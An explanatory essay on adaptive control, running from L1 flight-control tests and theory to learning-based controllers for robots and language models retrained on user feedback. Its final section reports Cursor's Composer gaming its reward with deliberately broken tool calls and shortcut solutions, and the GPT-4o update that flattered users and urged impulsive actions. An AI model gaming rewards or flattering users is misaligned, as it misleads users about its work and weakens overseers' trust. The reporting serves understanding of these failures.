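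The team first used a conventional adaptive law to confirm that their set-up reproduced the failures Rohrs had found, then restored stability by adding some of the published repairs. The L1 law kept the loop stable and predictable. In earlier tests on the same aircraft, it had recovered quickly from a locked aileron or rudder, whereas the autopilot alone would have gone unstable. Since the repaired older laws also stayed stable despite the hidden dynamics, the case for L1 depends on its predictability, which is harder to judge from tests by its own developers.

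In 2010, NASA's Langley centre tested the L1 law in remotely controlled flights of a 5.5 per cent scale model of an airliner, with wings about two metres across. A model that small rotates more than four times as quickly as the real aircraft. The law worked without a baseline controller. The engineers designed it at one condition, 80 knots and an angle of attack of 4 degrees, and used the same settings at every other condition, with no gain schedule. The University of Illinois group says that the speed dropped to 40 knots in some tests.

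Beyond an angle of attack of about 13 degrees, the model tends to roll off sharply. Three attempts to hold it at 18 degrees with the stick connected directly to the control surfaces all failed. With the L1 law, the pilot held 18 degrees twice on one flight, and Hovakimyan quotes him as calling the aircraft "well controllable". On a later flight, the team flew the model through the stall until it was no longer fully controllable, to collect data on its aerodynamics.

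Pilots also rated landings that began well to one side of the runway. With direct control, they gave the normal aircraft a 4 and one with its pitch stability reduced to neutral a 10. With the L1 law, they gave these a 3 and a 5, and an unstable version a 7. When engineers degraded the aircraft's stability and damping further, by 125 per cent, the pilot called for the test to end. An engineer switched off the simulated fault, the pilot kept the L1 law engaged, and within ten seconds he was flying an aggressive turn.

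These results are impressive for a single design, but direct control is a weak baseline, so they show that feedback helps without showing how much adaptation adds. NASA made a fairer comparison on the same model by including a fixed robust controller and a simple linear damping system. When engineers degraded the aircraft, pilots' ratings showed the greatest overall benefit from the adaptive laws, although every controller was significantly better than direct control.

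### Is L1 control adaptive?

Critics argued that L1 control works because it is effectively a fixed controller. *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1–“Adaptive” Control* (Ortega and Panteley, 2014) gives a proof that takes only a few lines in the scalar case.

- The plant's equation, x' = ax + u, can be rearranged as u + θx = x' + mx, since θ = a + m.
- The filter's equation is u' = −k(u + θ̂x), which is the same as u' = −k(u + θx) − k(θ̂ − θ)x.
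- Substituting the first line into the second gives u' = −k(x' + mx) − k(θ̂ − θ)x.

Integrating the part that does not contain the estimate gives

u = −kx − km∫x dt

plus a constant. This is a *PI controller*, the standard industrial kind, which reacts to the error and to its accumulated total. Its gains k and km contain nothing unknown, so anyone could build it without an estimator. All the adaptation contributes is the leftover term −k(θ̂ − θ)x, and Ortega and Panteley prove that (θ̂ − θ)x tends to zero whenever the signals stay bounded. They also prove that if the PI controller fails to stabilise the plant, the L1 controller fails too.

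Any adaptive controller can be written as an ideal fixed controller plus an error term. The ideal gains normally depend on the plant's unknown parameters, but here the filter removes that dependence.

In the scalar example, the PI controller is stable for every a below k. With k = 10 and m = 1, the L1 condition guarantees stability only for a up to about 5.5, so the L1 guarantee is more conservative than a textbook calculation for the PI controller.

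Van Heusden, Talebian and Dumont (2015), in *Analysis of L1 adaptive state feedback control*, argue that when adaptation is fast, high gain in a loop that the filter creates inside the controller cancels the adaptation law's nonlinear features. Their argument holds for any adaptation law the designer uses. In the scalar case, a large γ keeps the prediction x̂ close to x. The predictor's equation then makes u + θ̂x nearly equal to x' + mx, however the estimate θ̂ behaves, and the filter again turns this into a PI controller.

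This matters once the plant has lags. With a = 1, m = 1 and the two 0.1-second actuator lags from the earlier examples, the limiting controller is stable only for k between about 1.3 and 12.3, while a plain fixed gain is stable from 1 to 16.2 on the same plant. Lag still limits the gain even with fast estimation, and the designer runs into that limit when choosing the filter.

The version of L1 designed for NASA's model airliner is even simpler. It samples the prediction error at regular intervals and multiplies it by a constant to estimate all the uncertainty as one lumped disturbance. For m = 1 and a sampling interval of 0.01 seconds, the constant is about −99.5. That calculation is linear, and the controller in its original form is a linear system with constant coefficients. It also stores no parameters learned from earlier flight, which is consistent with how quickly the aircraft behaved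 normally once the fault was gone.

### The objections and the replies

Ioannou, Annaswamy, Narendra and colleagues (2014), in *L1-Adaptive Control*, compared the L1 method with standard adaptive control on a simple plant whose variables are all measured, and concluded that the filter worsens the bounds on both performance and stability margin. They also objected to the very high adaptation gains, which they say reduce robustness to unmodelled dynamics and make the equations numerically *stiff*, meaning that a computer has to take tiny steps to solve them. In the scalar example with m = 1, x = 1 and γ = 10,000, the simplest numerical method needs steps shorter than a ten-thousandth of a second. If x doubles, the steps must be a quarter as long. A companion critique, *What is L1 adaptive control*, argues that published comparisons favouring the method do not show which difference in the designs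 produced the result.

Hovakimyan's group rejected all these criticisms. On its University of Illinois page, the group calls the theoretical claims of Ioannou and colleagues "plainly wrong", says the same of an earlier paper by Ortega and Panteley, and links to detailed rebuttals. On stiffness, Hovakimyan responds in her slides that a higher gain requires a faster processor, but the sensors and actuators can keep their ordinary rates.

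The University of Illinois' *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* acknowledges that L1 control resembles PI control. It describes the L1 controller for a known linear plant with an unknown disturbance as a PI controller with two changes: the integrator acts on the prediction error, and a filter follows it. It claims that the integrator's gain can then be as high as the processor permits, so the controller can cancel rapidly varying uncertainty. It adds that, unlike several fixed designs, L1 does not have to invert the desired dynamics explicitly, and so applies to more kinds of nonlinear plant.

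The two sides disagree less about the limit itself than their tone suggests. Ortega and Panteley quote the abstract of a 2011 paper by Hovakimyan and three co-authors, which states that L1 controllers "approximate an implementable non-adaptive linear controller". The developers consider this a merit, because engineers can calculate the margins of a controller that behaves linearly, while the critics conclude that the estimator is superfluous. The critics have the stronger argument for linear plants with constant parameters and full measurements, the case their proof covers. Flying the L1 law against its own linear limit could settle the question outside those conditions, but the tests on the model airliner did not include that comparison.

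### NASA's own law in the same limit

Nhan Nguyen of NASA, a co-author of both F/A-18 studies, designed a different modification and found the same kind of limit. Nguyen, in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, adds a leak to the standard law whose strength ν he derives from optimal control. One of his examples is the unstable plant x' = x + u, which has to follow a model whose output xm has settled at 1. The controller is u = 1 − θx, with

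θ' = γ[x(x − xm) − νx²θ]

When γ is very large, θ moves until the bracket is zero, so that θx = (x − xm)/ν. The control is then

u = 1 − (x − xm)/ν

This is ordinary proportional feedback with a constant gain of 1/ν. With ν = 0.2, the gain is 5 and the loop tolerates a delay of 0.28 seconds. In Nguyen's simulation, the standard adaptive law, which has no leak, became unstable with a delay of 0.002 seconds.

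Tolerating more delay makes the output less accurate. It settles at 1.5 instead of 1, whereas the standard law would remove the error completely if there were no delay. Halving ν to 0.1 reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.22 but cuts the tolerable delay to 0.15 seconds. A designer choosing a fixed gain by hand would face the same trade-off between accuracy and delay tolerance.

Nguyen presents the linear limit as an advantage because it lets him calculate the delay margin in advance. He could not do that for leakage or the e-modification, which remain nonlinear however fast they adapt. When he doubled the command, the output doubled from 1.5 to 3 under his law but rose from 1.28 to 2.18 under leakage.

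Certification also requires predictability. Xargay and colleagues name three obstacles to approving adaptive flight controls: the response is hard to predict, the tools for guaranteeing robustness are limited, and there is no systematic way to trade adaptation against performance and robustness. Fast laws with linear limits overcome these obstacles largely by giving up what made them adaptive. Slower laws that store what they learn, like the F-15's network, still face all three. The laws in these tests flew on bombs, unmanned vehicles, or research aircraft whose pilots could fly without them.

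## Learned controllers that keep adapting: linear theory and robots

From about 2017, researchers working in both machine learning and control restated the dispute between fixed and adaptive designs as a question about data. Most of the classical proofs concern long-run behavior. Matni and colleagues point out that the newer work studies how well a controller performs after a given, finite amount of data. A designer who has fitted a model to measurements can either guard against the model's error or trust the model and keep refining it, and the new theory quantifies how much performance is lost with each choice.

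Most of this work uses the *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR). This is the LQG problem that MIT solved for the F-8, except that sensors measure every quantity in the plant directly. Time advances in steps:

xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + buₜ + wₜ

Here w is random noise, and a multiplies the deviation x at each step, so without control the plant is unstable when a exceeds 1. Each step adds a penalty of qx² for deviation and ru² for control effort. A designer who knows a and b can calculate the best controller, which is a fixed gain, u = −kx. If the plant has several changing quantities, a and b become matrices.

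### Guarding against the error or ignoring it

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, run experiments on the plant, fit a and b by least squares, and calculate how far the estimates could be from the truth. They then design a fixed controller for the worst plant within that distance. This is more cautious than the alternative, *certainty equivalence*, which means designing the controller as if the estimates were exact.

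In one simulation, certainty equivalence and the cautious procedure were tested on a plant with three weakly connected quantities, each of which grows by about 1 per cent per step without control. The objective penalised control effort a thousand times as heavily as deviation. After 60 experiments of six steps each, certainty equivalence stabilised the plant in only about 80 of 100 repetitions, and the designer got no warning of the failures. The cautious procedure does give a warning, because it finds no solution when the uncertainty is too large. But when certainty equivalence did stabilise the plant, it often performed better than the cautious procedure.

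A version with one state variable shows why. Let b = 1, q = 0.001 and r = 1. Suppose the designer estimates that a is 0.95 and knows the true value is between 0.89 and 1.01. The table gives the running cost of three designs as a multiple of the lowest possible cost for each plant.

| Design | Gain k | a = 0.89 | a = 0.95 | a = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the estimate | 0.0089 | 1.02 | 1.00 | unstable |
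| Lowest average cost over the range | 0.0225 | 1.29 | 1.14 | 1.38 |
| Lowest worst-case cost over the range | 0.0425 | 2.11 | 1.68 | 1.00 |

Because control effort is penalized so heavily, a designer who assumes the plant is stable without control will apply very little. This is nearly optimal if the assumption is right, but the plant's state diverges if a is actually 1.01. The worst-case design always keeps the plant stable, but its cost is more than twice the minimum on the most stable plant.

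Dean and colleagues proved that the excess cost of their cautious controller grows at most in proportion to the estimation error ε. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that the excess cost of certainty equivalence grows only with ε², because the cost curve is flat at its lowest point and a small error in the gain raises the cost very little. If a, b, q and r are all 1, overestimating a by 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 raises the cost by 0.3, 1.3 or 5.2 per cent respectively. The estimation error typically shrinks as 1/√N after N experiments, so the excess cost of certainty equivalence shrinks as 1/N.

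The squared rate applies only when ε is small enough, and Mania and colleagues stress that certainty equivalence needs a much smaller error than the cautious design to guarantee stability. They prove the same rate for LQG problems, where sensors measure only part of the plant. The error may have to be very small in these problems. For the plant in Doyle's example, no guarantee is possible unless the actuator error is below about 1 per cent.

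For several years, robust control therefore looked safer but slower to improve. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a tighter proof to show that a version of robust control also improves as 1/N, so the slowness came from the earlier analysis. The constants still differ. The bound for robust control multiplies the number of unknown parameters by the effect of the most damaging direction of error, whereas the bound for certainty equivalence adds up the effects of all directions. With ten unknowns and one dominant direction, the robust bound is up to ten times larger. Simulations in the paper suggest that this gap is real, but Fujinami and colleagues have not proved that it is unavoidable.

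They also analysed the middle row of the table, which roboticists call *domain randomisation*. The designer chooses the controller with the lowest average cost over a random sample of plants. If the sample covers the probable range of the true plant, this method eventually improves with data as fast as certainty equivalence, which is the best rate possible. With little data, robust control should do best. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that domain randomisation needs more data than robust control to start working, but less than certainty equivalence, and their simulations support this. However, their proof requires more data for domain randomisation than for either of the other methods.

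### Regret

The comparison so far assumes that the designer first collects data and then fixes the controller. An adaptive controller has to learn while it runs. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, Feldbaum named this task of probing a plant while steering it *dual control* in 1960. Learning theorists measure the performance lost by learning during operation as *regret*, the total cost over T steps minus the total cost of the best controller for a plant known from the start. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average excess cost per step goes to zero.

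A rough calculation, ignoring constants and logarithms, shows how fast regret must grow. Suppose the controller adds random test movements of variance σ² to its commands. Over T steps, these movements add about σ²T to the regret and reduce the estimation error to about 1/(σ√T).

- With the cautious design, the excess cost per step is proportional to the error, so T steps cost √T/σ. The total is lowest when σ² is T^(−1/3), which gives a regret of T^(2/3).
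- With certainty equivalence, the excess per step is proportional to the squared error, so T steps cost 1/σ². The total is lowest when σ² is 1/√T, which gives a regret of √T.

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Mania and colleagues (2018) proved that regret over T steps grows as T^(2/3) for an algorithm that repeats the cautious design with ever longer stretches of data, and that this algorithm cannot do better. Mania and colleagues then obtained √T by designing the controller as if the estimated model were exact. Over a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

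Many learning problems with a cost curve of this shape allow regret to grow only as the logarithm of T, and some researchers had conjectured the same for LQR. Simchowitz and Foster (2020) disproved this in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*. Take the plant with a = b = 1 and the penalties q = r = 1, whose best gain is k = 0.618. A plant with a = 1.0618 and b = 1.1 behaves identically under that gain, since 1.0618 − 1.1 × 0.618 equals 1 − 0.618. Its best gain is 0.639, but no amount of data collected at a gain of 0.618 would distinguish the two plants. Åström had made the same observation about the Rohrs example, where the data determine only one combination of two gains.

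To tell such plants apart, the controller has to depart from the gain that seems best, which adds regret. In the calculation above, the test movements add σ²T and the remaining error adds 1/σ². The product of these terms is T, so their sum is at least 2√T for any choice of σ. Simchowitz and Foster proved a version of this bound for every algorithm, however it explores. For a plant with dₓ moving quantities and dᵤ control inputs, the lowest achievable regret grows as √(dᵤ²dₓT). A certainty-equivalent controller with simple added noise achieves this rate, provided that it keeps refining its estimates.

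The exceptions follow from the same argument. If the designer knows b, only one plant fits the behavior seen under the current gain, so data from ordinary operation are enough to identify it. Lee, Rantzer and Matni (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification*, cite earlier proofs that regret is then only logarithmic, or a power of the logarithm. The second exception is when control effort carries no penalty. The best gain is then a/b, and every plant that behaves identically under that gain has the same ratio a/b, so the controller doesn't need to tell them apart. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) covers problems in which the penalty on effort may be zero, and obtains polylogarithmic expected regret. *Controller Identifiability* (2026) distinguishes in general between identifying the whole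 model and determining its best feedback gain.

### What the regret bounds assume

Several of these algorithms start from a controller that already stabilises the true plant. Dean and colleagues suggest finding one in separate experiments, so someone has to solve the robust design problem at least roughly before adaptation can begin. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) removes this requirement. It starts with model-reference adaptation of the kind that Parks made provably stable, and optimises the cost later. The designer must instead supply a stable system that the plant can physically imitate.

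The rates also describe how regret grows over time and can hide large constants, so a robot whose controller has a good rate over a million steps can still fall over in its first minute. Lee and colleagues note that for some classes of plant, regret may depend exponentially on the number of moving quantities.

The most important assumption for the older dispute is that the true plant belongs to the class of models the learner can fit. The plant must follow a linear equation with constant a and b, and have no hidden lags. Rohrs had attacked this assumption in the stability proofs of 1980. When it fails, more data give a more precise estimate of the wrong model, and the mismatch still hurts performance at every step.

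Lee and colleagues calculate that price for a case close to modern practice. They assume that the plant's matrices are a weighted sum of a few *basis matrices*, for example because the plant depends on a few physical quantities such as its mass. The designer learns the basis in advance from data on related plants, so it is slightly wrong. The controller then estimates only the weights while it runs. Let d be the mismatch between the learned basis and the true one, and let n be the number of weights. Without constants and logarithms, their bound on regret is

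√(n·dᵤ·T) + √d·T

For a plant with 12 state variables and 4 inputs, a learner without prior knowledge has to estimate 192 numbers, and its regret grows as about 13.9√T. For a learner given three basis matrices, the first term of the regret is only 3.5√T, but with d = 0.001 the second term is 0.032T. After about 108,000 steps, or 36 minutes at 50 steps a second, the learner without prior knowledge has the lower regret. The neglected constants could change these figures greatly, but not the pattern. Prior knowledge helps most early on, when an aircraft or robot needs to adapt quickly, but any error in it that the controller cannot correct eventually dominates the regret.

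### A fixed policy for many simulated robots

Robot designers face the same choice when they replace gains with a neural network, called a *policy*, that turns the robot's measurements into motor commands. Domain randomisation is the robotics counterpart of the fixed robust controller. The designer trains the policy in a simulator that randomly varies friction, mass or motor strength, then installs the policy unchanged on the real robot. Fujinami and colleagues list autonomous racing and robotic control among the uses of domain randomisation.

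The method has the same main weakness as any single fixed gain. In the earlier table, the gain that does best on average has a control cost 14 per cent higher than necessary on the central plant and 38 per cent higher on the unstable one. A wider range of simulated conditions makes the policy more cautious everywhere.

In LQR, averaging also protects against instability, since a single unstable plant with non-zero probability makes the average cost infinite. Robot training usually lacks this protection, because a simulated fall ends the attempt and adds only a finite penalty. A policy can then score well on average while falling in a few rare conditions. A worst-case design would not allow that, but Fujinami and colleagues note that robust control needs heavy computation even for linear plants, while domain randomisation works with ordinary gradient methods.

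### Frozen weights with a memory

A policy does not need changing weights to adapt, as a one-line example shows. Take the plant xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + uₜ without noise, and let the policy remember its previous measurement and command. It computes

uₜ = −âxₜ, with â = (xₜ − uₜ₋₁)/xₜ₋₁

Suppose a = 3, x starts at 1 and the first command is 0. The next measurement is 3, so â is 3, the next command is −9, and x goes to zero. If a is −5, the same program finds â = −5 and also brings x to zero. A constant gain k stabilises only plants with a within 1 of k. The formula with memory works for every a, although only the two remembered numbers in the program ever change.

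*Rapid motor adaptation* (2021) uses neural networks to help walking robots adapt to different conditions. In simulation, each robot's load, friction and motor strength are known. One network compresses these values into a few numbers, which the walking policy learns to use. The values are unknown on a real robot, so another network learns to infer the compressed numbers from the robot's recent movements and commands. The weights of the policy and the inferring network stay frozen after deployment.

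The arrangement resembles Honeywell's design for the F-8, which combined constant filters with a gain schedule. The company's engineers called that design adaptive. A frozen policy with a memory is adaptive by the same standard, because its response to a given measurement depends on what has happened to the robot. For example, the robot may behave differently on ice after a long walk on carpet than it would if it started on ice.

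Freezing the weights still limits what can go wrong. If the memory covers only the last second or so, a disturbance cannot affect the policy for longer than that, and switching the robot off and on restores its original behaviour. The parameters cannot drift over hours as they did in the Rohrs example. But the policy can only choose among responses it learned in the simulator. If no simulated robot ever had a broken leg, the inferred numbers cannot represent one when the real robot breaks a leg.

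The memory also depends on informative data, known in adaptive control as persistent excitation. In the example, if the previous x was 0.01 and noise adds 0.05 to the next measurement, the estimate of a is wrong by 5. A trained network can reduce this error by averaging over a longer history, but then it responds more slowly to a real change. Similarly, a robot that stands still can hardly learn how slippery the floor is.

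### A frozen network with adaptive coefficients

*Neural-Fly*, a controller for drones in strong wind published in 2022, uses a neural network trained in advance on flight data from several wind conditions. The network's last layer multiplies the outputs of the earlier layers by a set of coefficients and adds up the results. During flight, the controller updates only these coefficients and keeps the earlier layers fixed.

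This split makes a stability proof possible. In a version with one moving quantity, let φᵢ(x) be the outputs of the frozen layers, θᵢ the ideal coefficients for the present wind, and d(x) the part of the wind's effect that no choice of coefficients reproduces:

x' = u + Σθᵢφᵢ(x) + d(x)

The controller cancels the predicted wind and adds ordinary feedback, u = −kx − Σθ̂ᵢφᵢ(x), and it adapts each coefficient by θ̂ᵢ' = γxφᵢ(x). The Lyapunov function is the familiar one, V = x²/2 + Σ(θ̂ᵢ − θᵢ)²/(2γ). The terms with the unknown θᵢ cancel, which leaves

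V' = −kx² + x·d(x)

If d is zero, V never increases, whatever functions the network has learned. The proof requires the φᵢ to be known, and to be bounded whenever x is bounded, but they need no physical meaning. If |d| can be as large as D, V is certain to fall only while |x| is larger than D/k, and the coefficients can drift when |x| is smaller. The designer therefore needs leakage or another of the fixes developed after the Rohrs counterexample.

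The adaptive network on NASA's F-15 had the same structure as Neural-Fly, but its engineers chose the signals by hand, while Neural-Fly learns them from data. The basis matrices of Lee and colleagues are the linear equivalent, and their result describes the risk. Three or four coefficients adapt quickly, but any wind effect outside the span of the learned functions causes error throughout the flight.

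Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) divide the work differently in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*. They use Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner and a standard benchmark in reinforcement learning. A policy trained by reinforcement learning decides how the joints should move, and a conventional model-reference adaptive controller makes the joints follow. This controller treats each of the six joints as a separate damped spring with unknown constants, and everything else as a disturbance.

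Vernade and colleagues report that the combination runs well and keeps adapting when the joints' dynamics change. They also propose it for legged robots on changing ground, for prostheses, and for robot arms whose load depends on the object they hold. Their evidence comes from one simulated robot. They say the joint model is useful only when the lumped disturbance is small, but a foot striking hard ground produces a large one.

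### Updating the whole network on the robot

A policy that could change all its weights on the robot would not be limited to what its designers had put into a basis or a simulator, but it would lose the stability proof. The cancellation in V' works because each unknown coefficient multiplies a known function. Weights in the earlier layers act through the later ones, so the error is no longer a sum of such products. Krstic (2021), in *Control has met learning*, described six decades of adaptive control as a checklist for learning-based control, including properties that new methods should try to guarantee and others that researchers have shown to be out of reach.

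Matni and colleagues wrote in 2019 that robots trained by model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy without fitting a model of the plant, had not got beyond simulations and highly controlled laboratories because the training needed so much data and gave such variable results. On LQR problems, such methods can need at least n times as much data as certainty equivalence, where n is the number of state variables. Rapid motor adaptation and Neural-Fly avoid most of this burden during operation by doing the data-intensive learning before deployment.

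Updating every weight can also destroy skills the robot already has. Suppose a policy computes its command as w₁ + w₂ on carpet and as w₁ on ice, where the right commands are 2 and 1. Setting both weights to 1 is correct on both floors. The robot then spends a day on ice with a worn foot, which makes the right command 0. Training moves w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because w₂ has no effect on ice. When the robot returns to the carpet, its command is 1 instead of 2, although nothing about the carpet has changed. Machine-learning researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. A gain schedule avoids it by storing a separate entry for each condition. A network can keep training on stored carpet data while it learns on ice, but that data becomes misleading if the worn foot also changes the right command on carpet.

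Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn anything new, a problem called *loss of plasticity*. One cause involves a common type of unit, whose output is ws + b when that is positive and zero otherwise. Let w = 1 and b = 0, with inputs s between 0 and 1. Suppose an upset produces an error of 10 at s = 1, and the step size is 0.2. One gradient step lowers w and b by 2 each, to −1 and −2. The unit's output and gradient are now zero for every input between 0 and 1, so later errors in that range cannot change w or b. The X-15's gain changer had a similar blind spot once the electronics had saturated.

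Many units in a large network can go idle without any visible change in its behaviour. Weights that grow large have a similar effect, since each update then changes them relatively little. The problem shows only when conditions change and the robot relearns more slowly than it once did, so a tester would have to change the conditions and measure how long the robot takes to recover. A designer can restart idle units with small random weights, but this may disturb skills that still work.

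A robot that learns has to try actions whose results it does not know. In LQR theory the plant never changes, so these test movements can shrink over time. Their best variance, 1/√T, falls to a hundredth of its initial size after 10,000 steps. But a robot that is supposed to notice wear or damage has to keep testing for as long as it runs.

To guard against bad updates, the algorithm of Lee and colleagues stops learning and returns permanently to the initial controller if the plant's deviation or the controller's gain exceeds a set limit. This works in their setting because the initial controller stabilises the linear plant from any deviation. A robot's motors have limited speed, so, as with the rate-limited actuator earlier, there is a deviation beyond which no control law can recover. The switch to the backup controller has to happen before that point, and any test movement under way at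 the time may already have pushed the actuator in the wrong direction.

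## Language models retrained on live user feedback

Language models could have the same forgetting and loss of plasticity as robots that update all their weights, but most developers avoid this by freezing the weights after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job doesn't change its weights, and argues that this is a good thing for now. If every piece of feedback changed the model, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and enough feedback from well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training.

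Developers still learn from users, but in steps. They collect feedback, train a new version, test it and release it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has repeated this cycle several times a day, while OpenAI's major updates to ChatGPT's main model came months apart. Both companies have published cases in which feedback trained their models to do something unwanted.

### Cursor's completion model

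Cursor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will type next and suggests it, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing Tab. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains it on users' reactions. Too many wrong suggestions distract programmers, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

The post illustrates this with a simple reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

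0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and depends on factors such as the suggestion's length.

The training method, a *policy gradient*, has the model act somewhat randomly, then makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Like the MIT rule, it moves parameters along a slope, but it estimates the slope from trials instead of deriving it from a model of the plant. The estimate is valid only for the version of the model that produced the data, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can calculate the next step. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours, enough time for at least 25 million requests.

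The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the 28 per cent is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), and the gain came from showing fewer unwanted ones. These are the company's own figures, and they measure whether users accepted the code, not whether it was correct.

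The method also has a blind spot that control engineers would recognise. Suppose that in some situation the model shows a suggestion with probability π, which depends on a parameter θ through the usual S-shaped curve, π = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The average reward is π(p − 0.25), and its slope with respect to θ is

π(1 − π)(p − 0.25)

At π = 0.01 this slope is about 25 times smaller than at π = 0.5. If the model has almost stopped making a certain kind of suggestion, it will be slow to adapt when programmers start to want it, because they rarely see one they could accept. This is a lack of persistent excitation. The real model uses the same weights in many situations, so what it learns in one may help it recover in another.

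### Composer and its reward

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for the user. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) from users' sessions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions. A cycle takes about five hours.

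In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, the method made Composer's edits stay in users' code 2.28 per cent more often. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and response time by 10.3 per cent. These gains are small, and live feedback is only part of Composer's training. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trained Composer 2 by reinforcement learning on a large set of coding tasks in simulated sessions. Live feedback comes from real users, whom Jackson and colleagues consider much harder to simulate than a computer.

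Live training also led Composer to exploit flaws in the reward, a problem known as *reward hacking*. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to issue a correctly formatted tool call. Cursor originally threw out examples with invalid calls, so they received no reward or penalty. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. On a task with a 30 per cent chance of success, an honest attempt scores −0.4 on average, so a broken call, which scores 0, is the better choice. Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. The zero reward in Composer was accidental, whereas Tab's zero reward for showing nothing was deliberate and taught the model to hold back.

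In the other case, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so a risky edit could lose reward while a question could not. Cursor wants Composer to ask some questions when a request is ambiguous, but Jackson and colleagues explain that, because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask rather than edit never reversed. Without intervention, the editing rate would have kept falling steeply, but they noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

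Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder for the model to get away with. In a simulation, a cheating model gets a higher score, whereas real users notice that their work is not getting done. They assume that the reward measures what users want, and in both of these cases it did not. Reward hacking also happens in simulation. Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that the model solved one synthetic task, which required it to rebuild deleted code, by recovering a function's signature from a leftover cache file.

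### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

This was a discrete update, not continuous learning. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each, it trained a new version on a mixture of reward signals, combined changes it had tested separately, evaluated the result and released it with frozen weights. This process resembles auto-tuning more than adaptive control.

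The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account, which it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish measurements of each change's separate effect, so the thumbs signal's contribution is unknown.

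Testing changes separately could miss their combined effect. Suppose the main signal penalises a flattering answer by 1 point, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points for flattery. Any one change alone leaves a net penalty of 0.6 points, but all three together give a net reward of 0.2 points, so training starts to encourage flattery.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem in several ways:

- The automated evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy.
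- The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on direct harm by malicious users.
- In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update because it gave the A/B results more weight than the testers' unease. Those results were not independent evidence, because the company's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and OpenAI had just added those ratings to the reward. If people tend to approve of flattery, a test based on their approval cannot detect the same bias in the reward.

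By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, which reduced much of the effect without replacing its weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and that paying users were due to follow later on 29 April. The faulty version was in use for four to five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users.

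OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B results look good. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) had already reported harmful behaviour in models trained directly on user feedback with a combination of established techniques. The paper notes that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to take very harmful actions occurred on some of the only platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the conditions under which people's preferences bias a reward towards sycophancy and that bias then changes the model's behaviour.

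### Models that store what they learn in use

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* described a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change as users accept or reject its suggestions. According to the paper, continual learning at scale had not reached the most advanced models. Cursor's Tab model already came close to the hypothetical assistant, but its weights change only when Cursor releases a new version.

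*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes extracting reusable lessons from users' sessions and then training them into the model's weights. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) presents continual learning as a service for deployed agents.

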